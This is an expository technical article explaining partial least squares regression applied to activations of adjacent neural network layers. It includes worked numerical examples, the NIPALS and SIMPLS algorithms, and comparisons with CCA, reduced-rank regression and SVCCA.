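# Partial least squares regression between adjacent layers of a neural network

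## Two layers measured on the same inputs

Partial least squares (PLS) regression is a statistical method for relating two tables of different measurements on the same cases. It finds a direction in each table so that the values along the two directions covary as strongly as possible, repeats this to find more pairs of directions, and uses the pairs to predict one table from the other. Chemists have used it since the early 1980s, for example to predict a compound's biological activity from its physical properties.

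PLS can also be applied to two adjacent layers of a neural network. The cases are then inputs to the network, and the two tables hold what each layer computed for those inputs. PLS returns a short list of paired components and a linear map from the earlier layer to the later one. Both describe how the layers covary, which doesn't necessarily show how the later layer is computed from the earlier one. No published study appears to be devoted to PLS between adjacent layers, so determining when covariance does reveal the computation requires algebra, results with PLS in other settings, and results from other linear methods that researchers have fitted between layers.

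### From a network to two tables

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations, and each stage of it is a layer. A layer consists of units, each of which produces one number for a given input. These numbers are the layer's activations. In the simplest kind of layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the multipliers in the weighted sums, called weights, until the network does its task well, and they stay fixed afterwards.

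If the earlier layer has p units and the later layer has q, the trained weights between them form a matrix W with p rows and q columns. The entry in row i and column j multiplies the activation of earlier unit i as it feeds into later unit j. If the row vectors x and y contain the earlier and later layers' activations for one input, then y = σ(xW + b), where b contains the constants and σ is the nonlinear function.

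Running n inputs through the network and recording both layers gives two tables. X, from the earlier layer, has one row per input and one column per unit, and Y, from the later layer, has the same rows. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each token gives one row, so a few thousand short texts can yield hundreds of thousands of rows. The last step is to centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean from that column. From here on, X and Y refer to the centred tables. A unit that outputs 40 on every input becomes a column of zeros, however large its weights are.

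### Covariance, and a small example

The variance of a unit is the mean of its squared centred activations. The covariance of two units is the mean of the product of their centred activations, which is positive when both tend to rise above their means on the same inputs. The cross-covariance matrix, C = XᵀY/n, contains the covariance of every unit in the earlier layer with every unit in the later one. Its rows and columns correspond to the same units as those of W, so it is natural to compare the two.

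A case small enough to check by hand shows how much they can differ. Each layer has two units, and there are four inputs and no nonlinearity. The first later unit copies the first earlier unit, and the second later unit is the first earlier unit minus the second.

| Input | Earlier unit 1 | Earlier unit 2 | Later unit 1 | Later unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
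| 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The weights and the covariances come out as follows.

| Connection | Trained weight | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 1 to later 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Earlier 1 to later 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier 2 to later 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Earlier 2 to later 2 | −1 | 0 |

Earlier unit 2 has no connection to later unit 1, yet their covariance is 4 because the two earlier units are correlated and later unit 1 copies earlier unit 1. Earlier unit 2 connects to later unit 2 with weight −1, but their covariance is zero because this direct effect is exactly canceled by the effect of its correlation with earlier unit 1. An ordinary least squares regression on these four rows recovers the weights exactly, so the error comes from reading covariances as weights rather than from the data.

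With thousands of units per layer, C has millions of entries, and some summary is necessary. The singular value decomposition supplies one. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the earlier layer, given by p coefficients whose squares sum to one, and each v is a direction in the later layer. Projecting an input's activations onto a direction gives that input's score. The singular value s is the covariance between the scores on u and the scores on v. No other pair of directions has a larger covariance than u₁ and v₁. Each later pair has the largest covariance possible for directions at right angles to those already found, and the total number of pairs cannot exceed the smaller of p and q.

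In the example, the first pair is u₁ = (0.79, 0.62) and v₁ = (0.99, 0.12), with s₁ = 6.45, compared with 0.62 for s₂. This first pattern accounts for 99 per cent of the sum of squares in C. It shows the two earlier units moving together, and later unit 1 moving with them. This accurately describes how the layers vary but is a poor guide to the wiring, because earlier unit 2 does not feed into later unit 1. PLS takes its first paired component from this same decomposition.

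### What "adjacent" can mean

The simplest pair of adjacent layers is the activations before and after one matrix multiplication. The true map is then linear, and anyone who estimates it from activations can check the estimate against the weight matrix W. The activations just before and just after a nonlinearity are a less intuitive case. A function such as the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so each output depends on only one input, but C will usually also have large entries between different units because the units correlate.

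Most current interest is in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and there "adjacent" often means two successive points of the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a shared channel: a running sum that each part of the network reads and then adds its output to. If h is the stream for the whole text, one transformer layer computes

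h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′),

where h′ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Attention carries information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each token by itself, with a first matrix that typically expands the activations to a much greater width, a nonlinearity, and a second matrix that brings them back.

If X and Y come from the residual stream, no single weight matrix W connects them. Y also contains X, because the layer adds its output to X, and this alone can make a fit look good. Attention adds information from other tokens to Y, but PLS pairs each token's row in X with the same token's row in Y. The fit can therefore capture this information only to the extent that it correlates with the token's own activations in X.

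Transformers normalise activations at many points, and the scaling factor differs between inputs. This complicates PLS, which works across many inputs. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formulas on the ground that, for a fixed input, it is close to a linear step with one scaling factor.

### Why infer connections when the weights are available

Neuroscientists infer connections from activity because they have little choice. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that even a full map of which neurons connect would not show whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly, whereas researchers on artificial networks can read both directly from the weights. The paper likens weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program and regards them as what we ultimately want to understand. Estimating an artificial network's connections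 from its activations therefore needs justification.

Part of the defence is that connections between single units are hard to interpret. Individual units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, whereas a unit that was active only on the word "blue" would be easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues call a unit that responds to several such concepts polysemantic if intervening on its activations also changes the model's behaviour for each of them. A large weight between two polysemantic units connects two sets of concepts, and we can't tell from its size which concept is being passed on.

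Researchers have therefore looked for directions that combine many units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists principal component analysis, singular value decomposition and non-negative matrix factorisation among the methods researchers have applied to activations. PLS is closely related to these methods, but it chooses directions in two layers jointly. Their main limitation, which PLS shares, is that they cannot return more directions than a layer has units, whereas networks may represent more concepts than they have units, provided that few are active at once. The paper gives this as a key reason why the field has moved to sparse dictionary methods, which do not have this limit. One of these, the transcoder, learns to predict the next layer's activations, much as PLS predicts Y from X, but with a nonlinear encoder.

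Activations are also useful because they show which combinations of units actually vary on real inputs. W determines what would happen to any activations, including ones that no real input produces. Large weights out of a unit that hardly varies make little difference in practice, and many small weights can add up to a strong effect if the units behind them vary together. Voss and colleagues mostly looked at the largest weights, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much the many small ones contribute.

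The last argument is that a block may hold several matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Voss and colleagues handle this with "expanded weights", which they compute by multiplying the matrices together and either ignoring the nonlinearity or replacing it with the closest linear operation. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, this helped explain a unit that detects a black-and-white centre. The unit takes input from several others that distinguish black and white from colour, and the expanded weights show that together these detect an absence of colour in the middle of the image.

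The same technique failed on boundary detectors. These units respond equally to a change from fine texture to coarse and from coarse to fine. Fine texture excites them by one route and inhibits them by the other, so the two effects cancel in the product of the matrices and the connection seems to vanish. The same cancellation can occur with activations, because a covariance averages over inputs.

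Sharkey and colleagues object that interpretability researchers concentrate on activations and give little attention to how the weights compute them. In their view, activations pass through a network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms themselves. They direct this criticism at dictionary methods, but it applies at least as well to PLS, which does not use the weight matrix W. PLS components are best treated as a hypothesis about the computation, to be checked against the weights.

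### From econometrics to chemistry

Gaston Sanchez's *Commented Timeline* traces PLS to the mid-1960s, when Herman Wold's group at Uppsala University was solving statistical problems with long sequences of small least squares regressions. The first of these procedures computed principal components, and a version for canonical correlations soon followed. In the early 1970s Wold adapted the approach to path models, diagrams in which arrows link hidden variables that can be observed only through blocks of indicators. The method was known as PLS by the end of that decade.

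The regression method came from chemistry. Wold's son Svante and Harald Martens reworked the path-modelling algorithm for prediction, and the founding paper is Wold, Martens and Wold (1983), *The multivariate calibration problem in chemistry solved by the PLS method*. According to ChemistryViews' *History of Chemometrics*, Svante had coined the word "chemometrics" for a grant application in late 1971, to mean the use of statistics and computing to extract information from chemical systems.

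When two predictors are correlated, many different pairs of coefficients fit the data about equally well, and a small change in the sample can greatly change the ordinary least squares estimates. Wold, Ruhe and colleagues (1984), in *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression*, demonstrated PLS as a remedy on 15 compounds with eight descriptors each. They held out a third of the compounds at a time and predicted their biological activity from the rest. The squared errors summed to 3.16 for ordinary least squares, 2.06 for PLS with two components, and 2.11 for ridge regression, which stabilises the coefficients by shrinking them. This very small example therefore favours stabilising the regression in some way more than it favours PLS in particular. The paper also warns that predictors with large variance strongly influence the components, and recommends rescaling all predictors to equal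 variance when nothing is known about their relative importance.

The chemists' problem arises on a larger scale in a network layer, where thousands of units all respond to the same inputs. Even the two earlier units in the small example correlate at 0.89.

Herman Wold's *Systems Analysis by Partial Least Squares* (1983) compares least squares methods with maximum likelihood, the mainstream alternative. Least squares does not require the observations to be independent or to follow a particular distribution, which is convenient when the rows are neighbouring tokens of a text. But Wold held that one must generally choose between the most accurate predictions and the most accurate parameters, and that least squares gives the former. His argument therefore supports using the method to predict the later layer from the earlier one, but not reading the coefficients as connections between units,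 which requires accurate parameters.

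## How partial least squares extracts paired components

PLS builds its components one at a time. For each one, it solves a small maximisation problem, then subtracts the result from the tables so that the next component describes something else. The procedure needs only matrix multiplication, and it is short enough to do by hand when each layer has two units.

### The objective

Let w be a direction in the earlier layer and c a direction in the later one, with scores t = Xw and u = Yc. (The letter u now stands for a column of scores rather than a direction, as is usual in writing on PLS.) The covariance of the two sets of scores is

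tᵀu/n = wᵀXᵀYc/n = wᵀCc,

so the cross-covariance matrix C is enough to compute it for any pair of directions. PLS looks for the w and c that make wᵀCc as large as possible. Both directions keep a length of one, because doubling w would double the covariance without describing a different pattern.

For a fixed w, wᵀCc is the dot product of c with the vector Cᵀw. Since c is a unit vector, this is largest when c points the same way as Cᵀw, so the best c is Cᵀw divided by its length. The covariance then equals the length of Cᵀw, and its square is wᵀCCᵀw. The unit vector w that maximises this square is the eigenvector of CCᵀ with the largest eigenvalue. So w and c are the first pair of singular vectors of C, and the covariance is s₁.

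Reversing the signs of both w and c leaves the covariance unchanged, so anyone comparing components from two runs needs a sign convention. Lafaye de Micheaux, Liquet and Sutton (2017), in *A Unified Parallel Algorithm for Regularized Group PLS Scalable to Big Data*, require the coefficient of largest magnitude in w to be positive.

Rosipal and Krämer (2006), in *Overview and Recent Advances in Partial Least Squares*, split the squared covariance into three factors:

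cov(t, u)² = var(t) · corr(t, u)² · var(u).

Partial least squares can rank a pair of directions first because its scores correlate strongly or because they vary a lot. Canonical correlation analysis maximises only the correlation.

### A layer with two uncorrelated units

In this example, one layer has two units, x₁ and x₂, that are uncorrelated over the four inputs. The next layer computes y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂, so the trained weights are 1 and 3, with no cross-connections.

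| Input | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The covariance of x₁ with y₁ is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4, and that of x₂ with y₂ is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The covariance of x₁ with y₂ is (6 − 6 − 6 + 6)/4 = 0, and that of x₂ with y₁ is also 0. C is therefore diagonal, with entries 4 and 3. The first paired component, with w = (1, 0) and c = (1, 0), joins x₁ to y₁. The second, with w = (0, 1) and c = (0, 1), joins x₂ to y₂, so this time the components match the wiring.

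The pair of x₁ and y₁ comes first because x₁ varies more than x₂, even though the connection from x₂ to y₂ has three times the weight of the other and y₂ accounts for 9 of the later layer's total variance of 13. Both correlations equal one, so the three factors multiply to 4 · 1 · 4 = 16 for x₁ with y₁ and to 1 · 1 · 9 = 9 for x₂ with y₂.

As a result, the first component explains only 4 of the 13 units of variance, or 31 per cent. A single component built on x₂ would explain 69 per cent. Reduced-rank regression would produce that component, because it optimizes prediction for a given number of components. With two components, PLS explains all the variance.

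Rescaling all four units to a variance of one would remove this order. C would be the identity matrix, with both singular values equal to one, so any direction w, matched with the same direction c, would give the same covariance.

### The NIPALS algorithm

The classical algorithm for computing the components is NIPALS (nonlinear iterative partial least squares). According to the *Commented Timeline*, Lyttkens and Wold introduced this name in 1969 to replace the earlier "NILES". Many authors still use "NIPALS" only for the version that computes principal components.

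"Nonlinear" refers to the estimation problem, in which the unknown directions and scores are multiplied together. If one is fixed, finding the other is an ordinary linear regression, and the algorithm alternates between these regressions. The resulting map between the layers is linear.

For PLS regression the steps are as follows.

1. Take any column of Y as a first guess at the later scores u.
2. Compute w = Xᵀu/(uᵀu) and divide it by its length.
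3. Compute the earlier scores t = Xw.
4. Compute c = Yᵀt/(tᵀt) and divide it by its length.
5. Compute new later scores u = Yc.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until w stops changing.
7. Compute the loadings p₁ = Xᵀt/(tᵀt) and q₁ = Yᵀt/(tᵀt).
8. Replace X with X − tp₁ᵀ and Y with Y − tq₁ᵀ, then return to step 1 for the next component.

The loadings have a subscript to distinguish them from p and q, the numbers of units in the two layers. Before w is divided by its length, each of its entries in step 2 is the slope from regressing one unit in the earlier layer on u. A unit therefore gets a large coefficient if it moves strongly with the later layer's current scores. Step 4 does the same for the later layer's units, using t.

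Steps 2 to 5 form the inner loop. Since u = Yc, step 2 makes w proportional to XᵀYc, and hence to Cc. Since t = Xw, step 4 makes c proportional to YᵀXw, and hence to Cᵀw. Each full round therefore replaces w with CCᵀw, rescaled to length one. This is power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling. De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025) also note the resemblance to power iteration in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*.

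The iteration converges because any starting w is a mixture of the left singular vectors of C. Each round multiplies each vector's coefficient by the square of its singular value. The second coefficient therefore shrinks relative to the first by a factor of (s₂/s₁)² per round, and the others shrink at least as fast.

In the example, suppose the loop starts from u = y₁ + y₂, which is (5, −1, 1, −5) over the four inputs. Then Xᵀu = (16, 12), which has length 20, so the first w is (0.8, 0.6). The scores t are (2.2, 1, −1, −2.2), and step 4 gives c proportional to (16, 9), which is (0.87, 0.49) after rescaling. Later rounds move w towards (1, 0).

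| Round | w | Second coefficient divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.600) | 0.750 |
| 2 | (0.921, 0.389) | 0.422 |
| 3 | (0.973, 0.231) | 0.237 |
| 4 | (0.991, 0.132) | 0.133 |
| 5 | (0.997, 0.075) | 0.075 |
| 10 | (1.000, 0.004) | 0.004 |

Each round multiplies the ratio in the last column by 9/16, which is (3/4)² because the singular values are 4 and 3. Ten rounds are plenty for most purposes, but iterating until w changes by less than one part in 10⁸ would take a little over thirty.

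Convergence can be far slower when s₂ is close to s₁. If s₂ is 99 per cent of s₁, reducing the unwanted share a thousandfold takes about 344 rounds. A near tie between two singular values also makes the components themselves less reliable. Mixtures of the two patterns then have almost the same covariance as either pattern alone, so a slightly different sample of inputs can produce a different mixture.

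The loop can also stop at the wrong pair if it starts from a bad column. If it starts from y₂, then Xᵀu = (0, 12) and w = (0, 1), which gives t = x₂ and again u proportional to y₂, so the loop stops immediately at the second pair. This coincidence is unlikely with real activations. Rosipal and Krämer start from a random u, which makes it unlikely in this example too. Computing the singular value decomposition directly avoids the problem. scikit-learn's *Cross decomposition*, the guide to the PLS methods in a widely used Python library, describes both options.

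If the later table has only one column, the loop needs only one round, because u is that column and w is proportional to Xᵀu.

### Loadings and deflation

Once the loop has converged in the example, t equals x₁. Both loadings are (1, 0), so step 8 sets the columns x₁ and y₁ to zero and leaves x₂ and y₂ unchanged. The only nonzero entry in the remaining cross-covariance is the 3 between x₂ and y₂. The second pass returns w₂ = (0, 1) and c₂ = (0, 1), with loadings p₂ = (0, 1) and q₂ = (0, 3). A second subtraction leaves only zeros in both tables.

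This subtraction is called deflation. Each entry of p₁ is the slope from regressing one unit in the earlier layer on t, and X − tp₁ᵀ contains the residuals from those regressions, so every column of the deflated table is uncorrelated with t. The next score is a combination of these columns, so it is also uncorrelated with t, as are all later scores.

Because the scores are uncorrelated, the variances explained by the components add up. Component k explains sₖ²/var(tₖ) units of variance in the later layer, where sₖ is its covariance when it is extracted. In the example, the first component explains 16/4 = 4 units and the second explains 9/1 = 9, for a total of 13. PLS extracts components in order of covariance, but dividing by the variance of the scores can change the order, so the second component here explains more variance than the first.

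The direction w₁ gives the coefficients for computing a score from the earlier units, while the loading p₁ gives how much each of those units changes when the score rises by one. The two are equal in this example because the units are uncorrelated. In the correlated example that introduced C, where the later units were x₁ and x₁ − x₂, w₁ is (0.79, 0.62) but p₁ is (0.75, 0.66).

The relation is simpler on the later side because q₁ and c₁ always point the same way. The length of q₁ is the slope from regressing u on t. In the second component of the example, u₂ = y₂ = 3t₂, so the slope is 3 and q₂ = 3c₂. In *Capturing functional connectomics using Riemannian partial least squares*, Ryan, Glonek and colleagues (2023) call the link between the two sets of scores the inner relationship, and they call the approximations of each table by its own scores and loadings the outer relationships.

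In PLS regression, it is enough to deflate one of the two tables, as Lafaye de Micheaux and colleagues show. The columns of the deflated X are uncorrelated with t, so the part of Y proportional to t adds nothing to their covariance with Y and does not need to be removed.

### From components to a fitted map

Let T contain the scores t₁, t₂, … as its columns, and let P and Q contain the loadings. The components then predict the later layer as TQᵀ. Applying this prediction to new inputs, or comparing it with trained weights, requires writing it in terms of the original activations.

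From the second component on, the weights apply to the deflated table rather than to X. After k components, X = TPᵀ + E, where E is what remains of X. Projecting E onto any of the k weight vectors gives zero. For w₁, for instance, the score before deflation is t₁, and deflation subtracts t₁(p₁ᵀw₁). The definition of p₁ makes p₁ᵀw₁ equal to one, so the projection becomes zero, and it remains zero after later deflations.

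Let W* be the matrix whose columns are the directions w₁, w₂, …, with the star to distinguish it from the trained weights W. Since EW* = 0, multiplying X by W* gives XW* = TPᵀW*, and hence

T = XW*(PᵀW*)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because PᵀW* is triangular with ones on its diagonal. Putting this T into the prediction TQᵀ gives XB, where

B = W*(PᵀW*)⁻¹Qᵀ

is the fitted map. Like W, it has one row per earlier unit and one column per later unit. In the uncorrelated example W* and P are both identity matrices after two components, so B = Qᵀ, which is diagonal with entries 1 and 3. These are the trained weights.

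The correlated example is a better test of the formula. Its second score is Xr₂, where r₂ = (0.66, −0.75) is the second column of W*(PᵀW*)⁻¹, rather than Xw₂ with w₂ = (0.62, −0.79). The fitted maps with one and two components are as follows.

| Connection | Trained weight | Fitted map, one component | Fitted map, two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier 1 to later 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Earlier 1 to later 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
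| Earlier 2 to later 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Earlier 2 to later 2 | −1 | 0.06 | −1 |

The one-component map explains 82 per cent of the variance in the later layer, but none of its four entries is close to its trained weight. The second component explains the remaining 18 per cent and corrects every entry.

Lafaye de Micheaux and colleagues call columns such as r₂ adjusted weights and argue that only these describe how each original variable contributes to a score. The scikit-learn library calls the matrix of these columns a rotation matrix. Reading w₂ as if it applied to the raw activations is therefore a mistake, though a small one in this example. The error tends to grow with more deflations.

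### When the map equals ordinary least squares

The two-component map recovers the trained weights because it is the ordinary least squares solution. Andreella, Finos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a power analysis for PLS-based methods*, give an equivalent formula for B that makes this easy to see:

B = W*(W*ᵀXᵀXW*)⁻¹W*ᵀXᵀY.

This is a least squares regression of Y on the k columns of XW*, converted into coefficients for the units in the earlier layer. If there are as many components as units in that layer, and none of those units is redundant, W* is square and invertible. W* then cancels, leaving the ordinary least squares formula, (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

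Some units in the earlier layer may be exact linear combinations of others, and this is always so when there are fewer inputs than units. Many coefficient matrices then give the same predictions on the data. Andreella and colleagues note that PLS with the maximum number of components yields the pseudoinverse solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

PLS therefore differs from least squares only when it stops early. The number of components controls how far B stays from the least squares solution. Stopping early biases the coefficients but can make them less sensitive to the sample and may improve predictions on new inputs. Researchers usually choose the number of components by cross-validation.

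PLS can need more than one component to match least squares, even when it predicts a single later unit. Suppose that unit computes x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated units in the earlier layer with variances 4 and 1. Their covariances with the later unit are 4 and 3, so the first PLS direction is (0.8, 0.6). *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) describes one-component PLS as ordinary least squares on the PLS score. Here that regression has a slope of 1.71, so the fitted coefficients are 1.37 and 1.03 instead of 1 and 3, and the fit explains 66 per cent of the later unit's variance. Adding a second component makes the coefficients exact.

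The unit computes one weighted sum, but PLS needs two components to recover it. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give a general warning that later components can improve prediction without identifying separate causes. Finding five components in a network does not imply that there are five separate connections or mechanisms.

For a single later unit, the PLS fit approaches least squares as components are added. Let Σ = XᵀX/n be the covariance matrix of the earlier layer, and let the vector g contain the covariances of the earlier units with the later unit. With k components, the PLS coefficients are the best-fitting linear combination of g, Σg, Σ²g and so on up to Σᵏ⁻¹g. The set of all such combinations is called a Krylov subspace. In the example, g is (4, 3) and Σg is (16, 3). These vectors point in different directions, so their combinations include every possible pair of coefficients, and two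 components give the least squares fit.

del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023), in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*, show that PLS reaches the least squares solution once the number of components equals the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ. The example has two, 4 and 1. If x₁ and x₂ had equal variances, one component would be enough.

Real activations rarely have exactly equal eigenvalues, but del Val and colleagues also bound the distance between the two solutions. Their bound depends only on how the eigenvalues are distributed. PLS does best when the eigenvalues cluster around a few values, so the earlier layer's spectrum is worth examining before interpreting the number of components.

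### Three variants that differ in deflation

PLS is a family of methods, and software often offers several. Léger and Chatelain (2025) note in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* that all the variants for two tables share the same first pair of directions. Later pairs differ because the variants deflate differently.

- **PLS-SVD** does not deflate the tables. It computes the singular value decomposition of C once and keeps as many pairs of singular vectors as the user wants.
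- **Canonical PLS**, also known as PLS Mode A, deflates each table by its own scores, so it subtracts from X what t explains and from Y what u explains.
- **PLS regression** deflates both tables by the earlier layer's scores t, as in step 8 above.

In the uncorrelated example, all three give the same two components. In the correlated example, their results differ, except that all three return the same second direction in the earlier layer, (0.62, −0.79), because with two units only one direction is at right angles to the first.

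| Variant | Second direction in the later layer | Second covariance | Correlation between the two earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS-SVD | (−0.12, 0.99) | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| Canonical PLS | (−0.12, 0.99) | 0.59 | 0 |
| PLS regression | (0.40, 0.92) | 0.72 | 0 |

In PLS-SVD the directions are at right angles within each layer, but the scores usually correlate. When they do, the variances explained by separate components overlap and don't sum to the total. The other two variants keep the earlier layer's scores uncorrelated, but PLS regression doesn't keep the later layer's directions at right angles. Its second covariance is also larger than that of PLS-SVD. Rosipal and Krämer cite a general result by Höskuldsson that the leading singular value after deflation is at least as large as the second singular value before it.

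Canonical PLS treats the two tables alike, which makes it less suitable for prediction. It connects each earlier score to its own later score and ignores links between different components. In the correlated example, the later layer is an exact linear function of the earlier one. Two canonical components explain only 94 per cent of the later layer's variance if each u is predicted from its own t alone, while two components of PLS regression explain all of it. Rosipal and Krämer also recommend the symmetric variant for modelling a relation between two sets of variables rather than for prediction.

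PLS regression is the natural choice for a pair of adjacent layers because the earlier layer (X) influences the later one (Y) and not the reverse, and a map from X to Y has the same form as the computation under study. PLS-SVD is still useful for a first look at the data, since its directions all apply to the original activations without adjustment.

PLS regression assumes that the earlier layer influences the later one and does not provide evidence for it. Swapping the two tables only transposes C, so the first pair of directions stays the same with their roles reversed. The algorithm would also fit a map from the later layer back to the earlier one with no sign of a problem. We have to know from the architecture which layer feeds the other.

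The variants also differ in how many components they allow. PLS-SVD and canonical PLS can extract at most as many components as the smaller layer has units, whereas PLS regression can extract as many as the rank of X. When a wide layer feeds a narrow one, as happens across the second matrix of a transformer's MLP, PLS regression can therefore return more components than the later layer has units.

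The surplus makes the components harder to interpret. Andreella and colleagues describe a remedy by Stocchero and Paris, which rearranges the finished model into two groups of scores without changing the fitted map B or the residuals. One group predicts Y and has only as many scores as the rank of Y, while the other is uncorrelated with Y.

### SIMPLS and very long tables

SIMPLS, which de Jong published in 1993, is an alternative algorithm for PLS regression. Its directions apply to the original X, so they need no adjustment afterwards. It keeps the scores uncorrelated by deflating C instead of the tables. As *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes, it computes the loading of each new component and removes from C everything along the loadings found so far. The next direction is then at right angles to all earlier loadings, which makes its scores uncorrelated with those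 of the earlier components.

SIMPLS and NIPALS give the same results when the later layer has one unit, but they can differ slightly from the second component on when it has several. *Jointly Sparse Global SIMPLS Regression* (2014) attributes the difference to SIMPLS fixing the length of the whole direction, whereas NIPALS fixes only the length of the part that is new relative to earlier directions. Lafaye de Micheaux and colleagues add that the two algorithms therefore give different predictions. A study of network layers should state which one it used, although both reach the least squares fit when all components are included.

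Working with covariance matrices instead of tables also saves memory. NIPALS can work with them too, since after each component it only has to replace C with C − var(t)p₁q₁ᵀ and Σ with Σ − var(t)p₁p₁ᵀ, using the current component's scores and loadings. Lafaye de Micheaux and colleagues recommend this kind of update when there are far more rows than columns. They also note that XᵀY is a sum over blocks of rows, so different machines can compute its terms in parallel.

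For a million tokens and a language model layer of 4,096 units, X alone has about 4.1 billion entries, while Σ has about 17 million regardless of the number of tokens. A program can therefore run the model on one batch of text at a time, add that batch's contribution to the running sums, and discard the activations.

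## How the components differ from those of other linear methods

PLS ranks paired components by covariance, one of several reasonable criteria. Other linear methods can rank a different component first for the same two layers, so which connections look important depends partly on the method.

### Four methods and what they maximise

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses a single layer, and its first component is the direction along which that layer's activations vary most. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each layer such that the two sets of scores correlate as strongly as possible, even if they vary little. PLS maximises covariance, so it also favours directions with high variance in both layers. Reduced-rank regression is least squares with a limited number of components, chosen to explain the most variance in the later layer.

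*On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction* (2020) notes that some authors count CCA as a PLS technique, although "PLS" usually refers to methods that maximise covariance.

PLS and reduced-rank regression differ by one division. Regressing the later layer on the scores t of a direction w explains

|Cᵀw|²/var(t)

units of variance, where |Cᵀw| is the covariance of t with its best partner in the later layer. Reduced-rank regression maximises this fraction, while PLS maximises only the numerator, for w of length one. Borga, Landelius and Knutsson, in *A Unified Approach to PCA, PLS, MLR and CCA*, obtain all these methods, along with ordinary linear regression, from a quotient of this general kind.

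*Generalized eigen, singular value, and partial least squares decompositions* (2020) presents PLS-SVD, reduced-rank regression and CCA as one decomposition with zero, one and two sets of constraints, respectively. These constraints correspond to whitening, which replaces a layer's units with uncorrelated combinations of them that all have a variance of one. PLS-SVD whitens neither layer, reduced-rank regression whitens the earlier layer, and CCA whitens both.

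The four-input example, in which y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂, shows the effect. The last two columns give the singular value for each pair of units.

| Method | Matrix it decomposes | x₁ with y₁ | x₂ with y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS-SVD | C | 4 | 3 |
| Reduced-rank regression | K_X C | 2 | 3 |
| CCA | K_X C K_Y | 1 | 1 |

In reduced-rank regression, the square of each singular value is the variance that component explains. The method therefore starts with x₂, which explains 9 units, while PLS starts with x₁, which explains 4. Because PLS chooses components by covariance, its first components may not be the most predictive, which matters to anyone who keeps only the first few or treats a component's position as its importance.

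In this example, CCA returns two correlations of 1, so it can't rank the pairs. The same problem arises for any activations just before and just after a matrix multiplication. If Y = XW, the scores on any direction c in the later layer equal the scores on the direction Wc in the earlier one, so every direction that varies in the later layer has a perfectly correlated partner. CCA can still count the connected directions.

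Reduced-rank regression also becomes simpler when the layer is exactly linear, because the least squares fit then reproduces Y. Its components are then the principal components of the later layer, mapped back through W. PLS components still depend on the variances of both layers.

Running PCA on each layer separately would not find the connections between them. In the example, the earlier layer's first principal component is x₁, which has 4 of the layer's total variance of 5, and the later layer's is y₂, which has 9 of 13. Matching components by rank would pair x₁ with y₂, but their covariance is zero.

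PLS, reduced-rank regression and CCA have equivalent criteria when both layers are white, meaning that each layer's units are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If only the earlier layer is white, PLS and reduced-rank regression give the same ranking. If only the later layer is white, reduced-rank regression and CCA agree, as *Canonical Portfolios* (2022) explains for models that predict asset returns.

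### SVCCA and directions with little variance

A wide layer usually has many directions along which the activations hardly vary. Whitening scales these directions up to the same variance as all the others, and when the number of inputs is limited, some of them will correlate with the other layer by chance.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any similarity score unaffected by every invertible linear change to a layer has the same value for all layers in the extreme case, where the activations have as many independent directions as there are inputs. A score built from canonical correlations is unaffected by these changes, so it cannot distinguish between such layers.

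Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) was an early answer to the problem. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) first reduce each layer to the leading principal components that together explain 99 per cent of its variance, because they consider many of the remaining directions to be mostly noise. They then apply CCA to the retained components and report the mean of the canonical correlations.

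Raghu and colleagues tested whether the resulting directions mattered by training two convolutional networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran SVCCA on corresponding layers, then restricted a layer to its leading SVCCA directions without retraining the network. In a fully connected layer with 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units. Keeping 100 well-chosen units gave lower accuracy than keeping 20 directions, which suggests that each direction combines several units. This is good evidence that a few directions can summarise a layer, although these directions came from comparing two networks rather than two adjacent layers.

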